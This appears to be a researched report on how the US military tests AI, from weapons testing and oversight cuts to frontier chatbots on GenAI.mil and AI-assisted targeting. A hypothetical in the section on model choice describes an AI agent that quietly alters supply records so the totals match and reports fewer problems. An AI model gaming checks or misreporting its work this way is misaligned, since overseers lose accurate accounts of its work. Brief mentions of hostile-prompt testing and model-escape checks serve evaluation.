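Suppose the Army wants a drone that recognises tanks in its own video and marks them for a soldier. On the department's fullest purchase route, called major capability acquisition, the drone goes through five steps:

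| Step | What happens | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The Army states what the drone must do | Army leaders |
| Developmental test | The company and government testers check whether the drone meets its specification | The Army's programme office, with oversight from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Operational test | Ordinary soldiers use the drone in realistic conditions to find out whether it does its job | The Army's test command, under a plan that DOT&E approves |
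| Independent report | DOT&E judges both the drone and the quality of the test | DOT&E |
| Production decision | An official decides whether to buy the drone in quantity | Usually the Army's acquisition chief |

The two kinds of test can produce different results. The drone might find 90% of tanks on a range with clear video, as its specification requires, but also mark so many tractors as tanks that soldiers stop looking at the marks. Developmental testers could miss that problem if the specification set no limit on false marks.

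In its report, DOT&E judges whether the drone is effective (troops can carry out the mission with it), suitable (it is reliable enough, and troops can maintain it and learn to use it) and able to survive enemy action. For weapons, it also assesses lethality. By law, a major programme cannot begin full-rate production until its operational test is finished and DOT&E has reported. The office can reject a test plan, but it cannot stop the Army from buying a drone that did badly in testing.

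The office's recent results show why operational testing matters. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it had enough evidence to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems in the year to September 2025, and found four effective, four partly effective and three ineffective. Over the previous nine years, 53% were effective, though 11 systems are too few to show a decline. Most of the programmes it covers are aircraft, ships, missiles and vehicles rather than AI, but large companies had built these systems to detailed specifications and the services had already tested them in development.

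DOT&E rated testing as adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, similar to earlier years. Reasons for the lower ratings included early fielding without an operational test, too little data, and differences between the tested and fielded versions. In 10 of its 28 reports on individual systems, DOT&E could not fully assess the system because early fielding and early tests had produced too little evidence.

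### Rules for autonomous weapons and AI

The US Defense Department has extra rules for weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human input. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define those levels or require a person to approve every shot.

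The directive requires developers to check the hardware and software rigorously and put the weapon through realistic developmental and operational tests. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. After the initial operational test, any software change requires a regression test, which reruns earlier tests to confirm that the change has not damaged critical safety features. The weapon must also be tested again if its behaviour changes, for instance because it has learned from new data.

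Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

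Some weapons do not need these reviews, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. The Army's imaginary drone would need no special review if it only marked tanks for a soldier, but it would need one if a later update let it attack them by itself. The two versions could use the same recognition software and make the same mistakes. The directive relies on the soldier to catch the first version's mistakes, as the Home Office relied on police to catch false matches. Only an operational test can show how often the soldier would catch them.

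In December 2024 the department issued Instruction 5000.98, on operational and live-fire testing, and Manual 5000.101, on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under the manual, testing continues after fielding, because models and data change, and covers the people who use a system as well as its software. In practice, DOT&E checks that a test plan covers the environments and threats the system will meet, with real users on realistic missions. The plan must also use equipment representative of what the factory will produce, include validation of any simulations, and have enough funding.

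These rules may change. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, and DOT&E has since said it will overhaul its policies and manuals. The January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed and requires the department's central AI office to align existing AI guidance with the strategy.

Britain's Ministry of Defence put its rules for military AI into one document, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers everything from office software to weapons, which is simpler than the American arrangement. Project teams must assess ethical risks, test throughout a system's life and keep records. Each main branch of the ministry names a senior person responsible for AI, and the riskiest projects need approval from the top of the department. But Britain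 has no equivalent of DOT&E that must report to the legislature. The British rules depend mainly on project teams doing the work and senior officials reading it, and the Nimrod safety case went wrong at those steps.

### Faster routes with fewer checks

The Army could also buy its drone by a quicker route. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes three alternatives to major capability acquisition: an urgent route for needs that troops have now, a software route for programs that developers release in frequent instalments, and a "middle tier" for prototypes and production runs that should take no more than about five years.

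Middle-tier programmes worry testers most. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of them. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. The law does not explicitly require it to oversee the rest. The services can still test those systems themselves, and no doubt often do, but nobody outside the service has to approve the test plan or report on the results.

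DOT&E's "action officers", the staff who follow individual programmes, told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. GAO did not report a case in which a service had done so, but programme offices do have an incentive to avoid independent tests, because they answer for cost and schedule and a test can delay or embarrass them.

DOT&E also decides what to oversee partly by price. Programmes go on its oversight list if they exceed the cost threshold for a major programme, attract a high level of interest from Congress or the department, or provide a critical capability in combat. AI software for a drone costs very little compared with a submarine, so it can fall below the cost threshold. The other two criteria let the office oversee a cheap but dangerous system, but only if someone notices it first. US cities have a similar problem with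 their price thresholds for reviewing software.

The department has also shortened the contracting that comes before any test. It often buys prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. Under Project Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of drones, officials went from concept to contract in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older procedures. The months saved could be used for testing. But a company can deliver a prototype before the Army has booked a range, written a test plan or trained testers, and the unit that receives it may keep using it untested.

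### Why AI strains the process

*The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) argues that the department can now field AI and other fast-changing software faster than it can test it. Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, who wrote the paper with John Robert of Carnegie Mellon University, are both former heads of DOT&E and have an obvious attachment to the office. Guertin has also seen the problem as a buyer, when he was the Navy's head of acquisition. Much of the paper is argument rather than measurement, but the mechanisms it describes are easy to check.

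The first problem is the pace of updates. In 2024 the Navy updated the Aegis combat software on a warship at sea, and the department's new AI strategy calls for using the latest commercial models within 30 days of release. Suppose an operational test of the Army's drone takes three months to plan and run, and the company releases a new model every month. By the time the report appears, soldiers would be using a version that nobody has tested in the field. Automated regression tests help, because a computer can rerun thousands of old videos overnight. They show whether the new model still recognises what the old one did, but they can't reveal new mistakes in situations that the videos don't cover.

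AI also multiplies the conditions that matter. Testers might want to try the drone over three kinds of terrain, in four kinds of weather, at three times of day, from four distances, against five levels of camouflage, and with and without jamming. That makes 1,440 combinations. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1% in each would take 300 trials without a failure per combination, or 432,000 in all.

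Testers get around this with a statistical method called design of experiments, which DOT&E promotes. They choose a small set of combinations that lets them separate the effect of each condition. Seven conditions that are each present or absent make 128 combinations, but a standard design can estimate all seven effects from eight of them. This works if the conditions act separately, so that snow makes recognition worse by about the same amount whether or not the tank is under a net. Conditions don't always act separately in image recognition, and a model might handle snow, low sun and netting one at a time but fail when all three coincide. Larger designs can detect some of these interactions, but only those that testers think to include.

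Military systems also depend on one another. The drone may need a satellite link, a command post's software and a missile battery that accepts its target data. Ten connected systems can form 45 pairs, and if each system has two software versions in service, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of versions. Schmidt and Guertin mention a drone that, once fielded, could not connect to a Navy ship, and AI guidance that failed under jamming. Exercises that bring several services' equipment together could expose such faults, but they are expensive and hard to arrange, and planners often cut them when money or time runs short.

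A computer can simulate thousands of flights in conditions that no range could safely reproduce. But a simulated tank may be easier to recognise than a real one, and a small error like this can make a poor drone look good. Testers therefore have to check the simulation against real flights before relying on it. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E rejected only one test plan and one overall test strategy, both because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

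The F-35 fighter shows how long that validation can take. Its operational test needed a simulator for combat scenarios too dangerous or costly to fly. The department underestimated the task, abandoned its first attempt and started again. The second attempt succeeded, and Schmidt and Guertin now call it a gold standard. By the time it was ready, the manufacturer had already produced more than 1,000 aircraft under step-by-step approvals, so the problems testers found cost more to fix. The legal barrier before full-rate production did little to limit how many untested aircraft the services bought. If a simulator for one aircraft took that long, a trustworthy one for a network of AI systems is probably many years away.

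### The cut to the independent test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 after it and 45 by January 2026. Fewer people lost their jobs than these totals suggest, because many posts were already empty. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the number filled before the order at 106. A defence official gave a lower figure at the time of the order, 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

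Hegseth's memo said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, Hegseth gave a broader reason: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who face enemy drones without a defence are also in danger, and a well-tested system that arrives three years late leaves them unprotected in the meantime.

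Delay is a serious problem. GAO's 2025 report found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. GAO thinks the main cause is that programmes start with optimistic assumptions about cost, schedule and performance. Programme offices often blame problems that come up in testing, but GAO sees testing as the point where those assumptions fail. Removing the tests would deliver weapons sooner, but with their faults unfixed.

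GAO proposes testing earlier and more often. It compared the department's policies with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for urgent purchases and software contained some of this, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, contained little. GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the Office of Senator Warren, it had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

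Besides cutting posts, the order ended DOT&E's contractor support within seven days. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a contractor, managed the office's test data, so action officers had trouble getting the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms they need for classified work. The office lost its senior civilian deputies, who had dealt with the services' acquisition chiefs on roughly equal terms, and the directorate that had handled emerging technologies. Action officers told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which matters because jamming is one of the most likely ways to defeat an AI-guided drone.

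The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in the same fiscal year. Some of the 92 had finished testing, merged with other programmes or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its attention, so the fall doesn't measure how much oversight was lost. Even with the shorter list, the office went from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to almost four, and it has fewer contractors to help.

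Nobody has shown that the cut let a faulty weapon through. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote in the annual report that the office had kept its objectivity and independence. The share of tests it rated adequate also held steady in fiscal 2025, but that year ended only four months after the order, and the services had planned most of those tests well before it. With fewer experts reading the plans, a steady share would also be weaker evidence than before. GAO warns of "undocumented" shortfalls, meaning that troops might receive a weapon with a weakness nobody had written down.

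By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, had asked Hegseth to explain. The law still requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version. But small agencies and foreign ministries could read the public reports for free, and many of them had access to no other independent evidence about American weapons.

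### What GAO learned about ten AI projects

DOT&E concentrates on weapons, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for AI across the department. Officials told GAO that the office's responsible-AI division was unlikely to fill its seven vacant posts during the current reorganisation. They also thought the department probably had more uses of AI than the 378 it had counted. Many of those uses are presumably office tools that need no test range, but the total is more than twice the number of weapons programmes on DOT&E's list.

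To find out what happens in individual projects, GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. The respondents included all the armed services except the Coast Guard, which belongs to another department, as well as Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

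- Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while seven said that somebody would.
- Four had not identified the operational risks, while six had.

GAO warns that 10 projects cannot represent the whole department. The four projects in the first answer may still have had requirements, such as for speed or range, that did not match the principles. The other two answers are stronger evidence of a problem. An office that has not identified how a system could go wrong has no basis for choosing test conditions, and one that does not monitor outputs will not notice when an update makes the system worse. Nine of the 10 projects had set up an oversight body or begun to, which suggests that this is easier than measuring how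 a system performs.

Some respondents described obstacles they could not remove alone. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps could not use the department's responsible-AI tools on classified networks. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. It has far more money and leverage than a city, yet city officials have made the same complaint.

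The council set up for the services to share their experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during this period that the council could have helped with. The central office said it had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The department has accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing.

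### Attempts to rebuild capacity

DOT&E hopes to make more use of others' tests. Its annual report describes plans to draw on data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and early use in the field, and to have companies build diagnostic tools into their software. Schmidt and Guertin also want sound developmental results to count towards the operational assessment. This would save time and could catch problems while they are cheap to fix, but it would also make the independent office more dependent on evidence from vendors and programme offices. To use that evidence safely, the office needs staff who can spot gaps in a contractor's testing, such as a drone tested only on sunny days, and it has lost many such staff.

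Congress has tried to help through the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's findings show the department is not complying. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) lists several sections on AI. The department must set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing and approving AI models, and a task force to build isolated computing environments where staff can try out models. Intelligence agencies must track how well their AI performs and set test standards for public models they run on classified networks. These provisions mostly create teams and frameworks, and whether they lead to more testing will depend on staff and money.

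The most practical project may be a shared test platform. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness" under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. A harness is software that feeds the same tasks to any model, scores the answers and records the results. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'*, the agencies wanted a harness that works with every vendor's products, runs on both classified and unclassified networks, and monitors models continuously. They also wanted benchmarks that are based on the government's own tasks and are hard for vendors to game. Proposals were due March 24.

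The request covers several things that ordinary benchmarks leave out. The harness must measure how a system performs when its network connection is poor or keeps dropping, and automatically attack models with hostile prompts. It must also let experts compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, and record the human workload as well as the result. That comparison would show whether a person catches the machine's mistakes. The National Physical Laboratory's test of police face matching included no such evidence.

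A harness would suit language models particularly well, because a new version could go through thousands of questions on the day it arrived. Offices would not each have to build their own tests, which few have the experts to do. The government would still have to write good questions, keep them secret and replace them as vendors learned what was on the test. The harness could also check each new recognition model for the Army's drone against stored video before anyone installed it. Soldiers would still have to fly the drone in the rain and under jamming to find out whether they could use it to find a tank.

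## Chatbots and targeting: the Pentagon's rapid adoption of frontier models

The US Defense Department began buying access to "frontier" models, the most capable AI models on the market, on a large scale in 2025. Most are large language models, and the same one can fill in a travel form, summarise intelligence or help to rank targets. Testers can define good performance for a drone that only has to recognise tanks, but this is harder for a model with so many uses.

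Evidence about such a model can concern its security, usefulness or reliability. A security authorization covers whether the system protects the data people enter. Tests of usefulness measure whether staff work faster or better with it. Tests of reliability measure how often it gives wrong answers or ignores instructions on the tasks it will be used for. A secure chatbot that saves staff time can still cite regulations that don't exist. The public record contains a fair amount about the security of the Pentagon's models, some anecdotes about their usefulness, and very little about their reliability.

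### Four contracts and a website

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to help develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. According to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025), the Pentagon did not say which missions these workflows would serve, so outsiders could not tell what to test for. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had recently produced a stream of racist and antisemitic comments after an update.

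On December 9, 2025, the department opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to its more than three million military and civilian staff. At first it had only Google's Gemini. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on people's computers, and that some recipients had never heard of the project. Two months later the site had 1.1 million users, according to *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (Breaking Defense, 2026).

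Some of this growth came from orders to use the site. Military Times (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Navy made GenAI.mil its required platform for generative AI on sensitive unclassified work and told its commands to switch by April 30. The number of users is therefore only a rough guide to how many people find the site helpful.

### The 30-day rule and the waiver board

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In the memo, he ordered the department's central AI office to arrange with vendors for their latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). He argued that models improve so quickly that the department cannot work with ones that are "months or years old".

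The 30-day rule is also "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. A vendor that held back the military version for another month of testing would do worse on this criterion than one that delivered immediately. The strategy doesn't require a model to pass any test within the 30 days, and it doesn't distinguish between models for paperwork and models for targeting.

Hegseth also listed "blockers" that the department must remove when they hold up experiments and fielding. They include test and evaluation, limits on data sharing, slow contracting and security approvals. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

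The board could presumably waive parts of the department's instruction on operational testing and its manual for testing AI, because both are policy rather than law. It can't waive the law that requires major weapons programmes to finish operational testing before full-rate production, but chatbots are not major weapons programmes. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

The strategy orders the AI office to track how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and their "mission impact". Funding will depend mainly on use and impact. Officials could define impact to include accuracy, but accuracy is much harder to measure than use. The only benchmarks the memo orders for the models themselves are for "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning.

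### Warnings about Grok

In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly agreed with xAI to use Grok in classified systems. Days later, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) described doubts about the model in several parts of the government:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Anthropic's Claude.
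- The Pentagon's central AI office declined to pursue Grok under the Biden administration. Its concerns included weak safeguards, training data that was hard to trace, and too little red teaming by xAI.
- A team at GSA wrote that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". GSA kept the model off its USAi platform, largely because of safety concerns.
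- The Pentagon's responsible-AI division circulated memos about Grok's safety. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, stepped down that month, partly because safety had become an afterthought.

Much of this comes from unnamed people, and the NSA's review is classified. Johnson answered the Journal's questions only by pointing to a public farewell post that praised the division's staff. The evidence about GSA is firmer because the Journal quoted its report. GSA had been more favourable in 2025, when its safety team tested Grok 4 and the agency concluded that staff could use the model within the team's guidelines, according to FedScoop. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be acceptable behind an agency's own safeguards and unsafe without them. Some officials thought Grok was good at playing an adversary, which is useful in war games.

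Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil. GSA said that it rigorously evaluates all frontier models and had followed its procedures. Neither reply included a test result. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper.

On March 15, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth whether the department had put Grok through any test and evaluation, a question the department could have answered with a date and the name of a test organisation. Her letter (Warren, 2026) draws on the Journal's reporting, so it does not independently confirm the warnings.

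### Eight companies and a presidential memorandum

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Until then, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), it had authorised only one frontier AI vendor for its most highly classified networks.

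Anthropic was not among the eight. It had insisted on contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. In August a federal judge called those actions "illegal and baseless" (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

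In a second letter, dated July 6, Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that Reflection had not yet released a model to the public. Outside researchers therefore had no Reflection model to test. As evidence that its use of AI was succeeding, the department had said that 1.3 million people had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. Warren asked how the department compares how accurate different companies' models are for a particular use, and how it checks AI-generated targeting information. She also complained of the department's "continued refusal" to answer questions about the contracts.

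President Trump's order on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on June 5. It tells agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". It also requires them to test the AI they adopt and to make sure that no vendor can materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on vendor changes could help testers a good deal, because test results apply only to the version tested.

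Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for requiring new models within a month and for leaving assurance to no particular office. The 30-day rule comes from Hegseth's January strategy. NSPM-11 gives the Director of National Intelligence and the defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, 120 days (until October 3) to submit standard methods for testing AI. But Kane and Chaudhry are right that it provides no money for the work. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if funds are available. The test methods may be partly classified, in which case outsiders won't be able to judge how demanding they are.

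Civilian agencies have been more public about their approach. In March, GSA announced it would work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology on clearer and more consistent ways to test models before agencies use them.

### What the security approval covers

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026. Both had cleared Impact Level 5, the department's standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Before deployment, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, and the NSA looks for ways that attackers could break in or the model could escape. A former official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous".

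This is real testing by government experts, but it is slow. Work on the military version of ChatGPT began in February and took more than six months, compared with the 30 days in Hegseth's rule. Updates to an approved product may well go faster. The work protects supply plans and personnel matters from spies, but it isn't designed to measure how often ChatGPT misquotes a regulation or adds up spare parts incorrectly. OpenAI has promised "reliable performance", but that is a vendor's claim, like the ones on the GovAI FactSheets.

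Officials seem to leave the comparison of models largely to users. One told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for text, and that people should be able to pick whichever they prefer for a task. This is sensible for office work up to a point, since staff soon notice which chatbot writes more clearly. But unless they read the original document, they are less likely to notice which one more often leaves important facts out of summaries.

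The evidence that these tools are useful consists mostly of success stories. In May the department told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Such an order normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). Another official said one team considered its AI-written report its best in five years.

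If the Army's figures are right, the order took between a sixth and a quarter of the usual time, which is too large a saving to dismiss. But the department chose which examples to present, and none included a count of errors. It could learn more by giving two teams the same exercise, one with AI and one without, and asking experienced planners to grade both orders without knowing which team had used AI. The trial would also have to count the time spent on corrections, and it would cost very little compared with a $200 million contract.

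### Language models in the Iran campaign

Pentagon and OpenAI officials say they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. The department uses other systems for that, including Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. The US used language models within Maven in its campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026.

Public accounts credit two different models. Citing the Washington Post, Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Asia Times, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wrote in a sworn statement that a government version of Grok, used within Maven, had enabled American forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in four days. Both accounts could be true, because Maven can use more than one model,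 but neither makes clear what each model contributed.

Stanley made the statement under oath, which gives it some weight. The Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) explains that the statement supported a Justice Department brief in an environmental lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. The government was arguing that shutting off the power would threaten national security, so it had a reason to stress how much the military needs Grok. According to Gizmodo, the government's memo called Grok one of only four proprietary models that could support the Pentagon's national security work. That is a judgement about capability, and the reported passages include no error rate.

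The number of targets struck in a day measures speed, and it rises with more aircraft, more missiles or faster software, whether or not the targets are the right ones. If one system proposes 1,000 targets a day and 1% are wrong, while a faster one proposes 2,000 and 3% are wrong, the second looks twice as good by the daily count but produces 60 wrong targets instead of 10. A high count also doesn't prove that people were careless. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 100 analysts working 12 hours each could spend over an hour on every target.

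A missile can land exactly where planners aimed it and still hit the wrong target, because they may have misidentified the building. To measure accuracy, the military would have to take a random sample of the targets that AI proposed and have analysts who had not seen the system's reasoning work out what was really there. Under the rule of three, a sample of 300 with no mistakes would rule out error rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A 1% error rate across all of them would mean 130 mistaken strikes, though nobody has said how many began with a suggestion from AI. Testers would also need to find out how the system behaves when the intelligence it relies on is out of date, and whether the people checking its output notice.

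On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members who had taken part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The military had not published any findings by October 23, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved.

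Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials involved in the unpublished review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that report, but its headline goes further than the officials did. Retired general David Petraeus has said that a human probably made the final decision, but this was his personal belief, not a finding. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, the strike can't be used as evidence for or against any particular model.

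### How much the choice of model matters

Letting staff choose models by taste, or ranking vendors by speed of delivery, is riskier if frontier models differ in reliability, and some people who know the models well think they do. People who had reviewed Grok in government told The Wall Street Journal that recent tests showed it was easier than other models to corrupt with manipulated or inaccurate data. Gregory Allen, who once worked on the department's AI strategy, did not consider Grok and Claude equals "across all of the capabilities that matter" to the military. These judgements date from February 2026 and came without published figures, and the models may have changed since.

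Staff could easily miss a large gap in reliability between two AI agents. Suppose both reconcile supply records, and when the totals disagree, one agent alters them to match in 1% of cases and the other in 50%. Both return records with matching totals, and the second may even look better because it reports fewer problems. The department could measure the difference by planting known discrepancies in old records and counting how many each agent reports. It would have to test the government versions, which have extra security functions and may behave differently from the commercial ones. The "evaluation harness" it asked companies to propose in March is meant for this kind of comparison.

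### The arguments for speed and for testing first

The case for moving fast is stronger for frontier models than for most military equipment. They improve so quickly that a model which spent a year in testing could end up less reliable than an untested successor. Waiting may also lead to deaths in war if a staff plans more slowly than the enemy. And if the department offered no chatbot of its own, some staff would probably paste sensitive documents into public ones. Hegseth writes in his strategy that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

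Using a system also reveals faults that no tester thought of. The strategy is to put AI in operators' hands, collect feedback "within days not years" and release corrections. This is reasonable for much of GenAI.mil's work, because somebody will reject a wrongly completed travel form, and the mistake wastes an afternoon. It works less well when nobody learns the right answer. An analyst may never find out that a summary left out the one report that mattered, and the military may discover that a target was wrong after people have died.

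Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in August 2025 that test and evaluation normally take much longer than the department had allowed for its first four contracts. Khlaaf also argued from published results that the companies' models would probably fall short of the usual defence thresholds for critical systems. The companies have since replaced those models, so that argument would need new evidence now. The objection about time depends less on the model. Testers can rerun thousands of questions overnight, but they still need weeks to watch planners or intelligence officers use a system under pressure and count the mistakes these users miss.

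Kane and Chaudhry accept much of the case for speed. They think the department was right to clear away many of its own rules, but object that it did not build up the staff and facilities to evaluate what it adopted next. (The hallucination scores they cite are from older models and are weak evidence about current ones.) Language models write fluently and can supply exact coordinates, so operators may trust them too much, which is known as automation bias. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators may learn to distrust it and work around it, and the department will have gained nothing by fielding it early. GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users show no sign of this distrust so far, but drafting a memo requires far less trust than choosing a target.

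A single 30-day limit suits some of these uses much better than others. A month is enough to check a new chatbot for office work if the questions and marking scheme already exist. It is probably too short for a model that helps to choose targets, unless testers already have realistic exercises and trained users available. The strategy required its main AI projects, including one on AI agents for planning and targeting, to hold a first demonstration with users by July 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August.

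## Fielding first and fixing later: a US Army network and Navy drone boats

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy relies on operators to find faults in AI while they use it. The Army and the Navy were already working this way in 2025, on a battlefield network and self-steering boats respectively. Both encountered serious faults as their prototypes reached the people who would try them out.

### The Army's network

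Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. For example, AI can label a vehicle in drone footage as a tank, and the network can pass the target to a gun crew. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: radios and satellite links ("transport"), computers and cloud servers ("infrastructure"), a shared pool of data, and the applications soldiers see.

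The Army has good reasons to hurry. It began fielding its existing network in 2004, and the war in Ukraine has shown that drones can attack a unit within minutes after it gives off a radio signal. Commanders want smaller command posts that can move before the enemy finds them.

In July 2025 Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software, won a $100 million agreement to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Defense News (2025) reported that they had 11 months. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado would try all four layers, and the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii would try rival software from Lockheed Martin.

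### The "very high risk" memo

On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. Chiulli concluded that an enemy was likely enough to gain lasting, undetectable access that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, lists the main faults:

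- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

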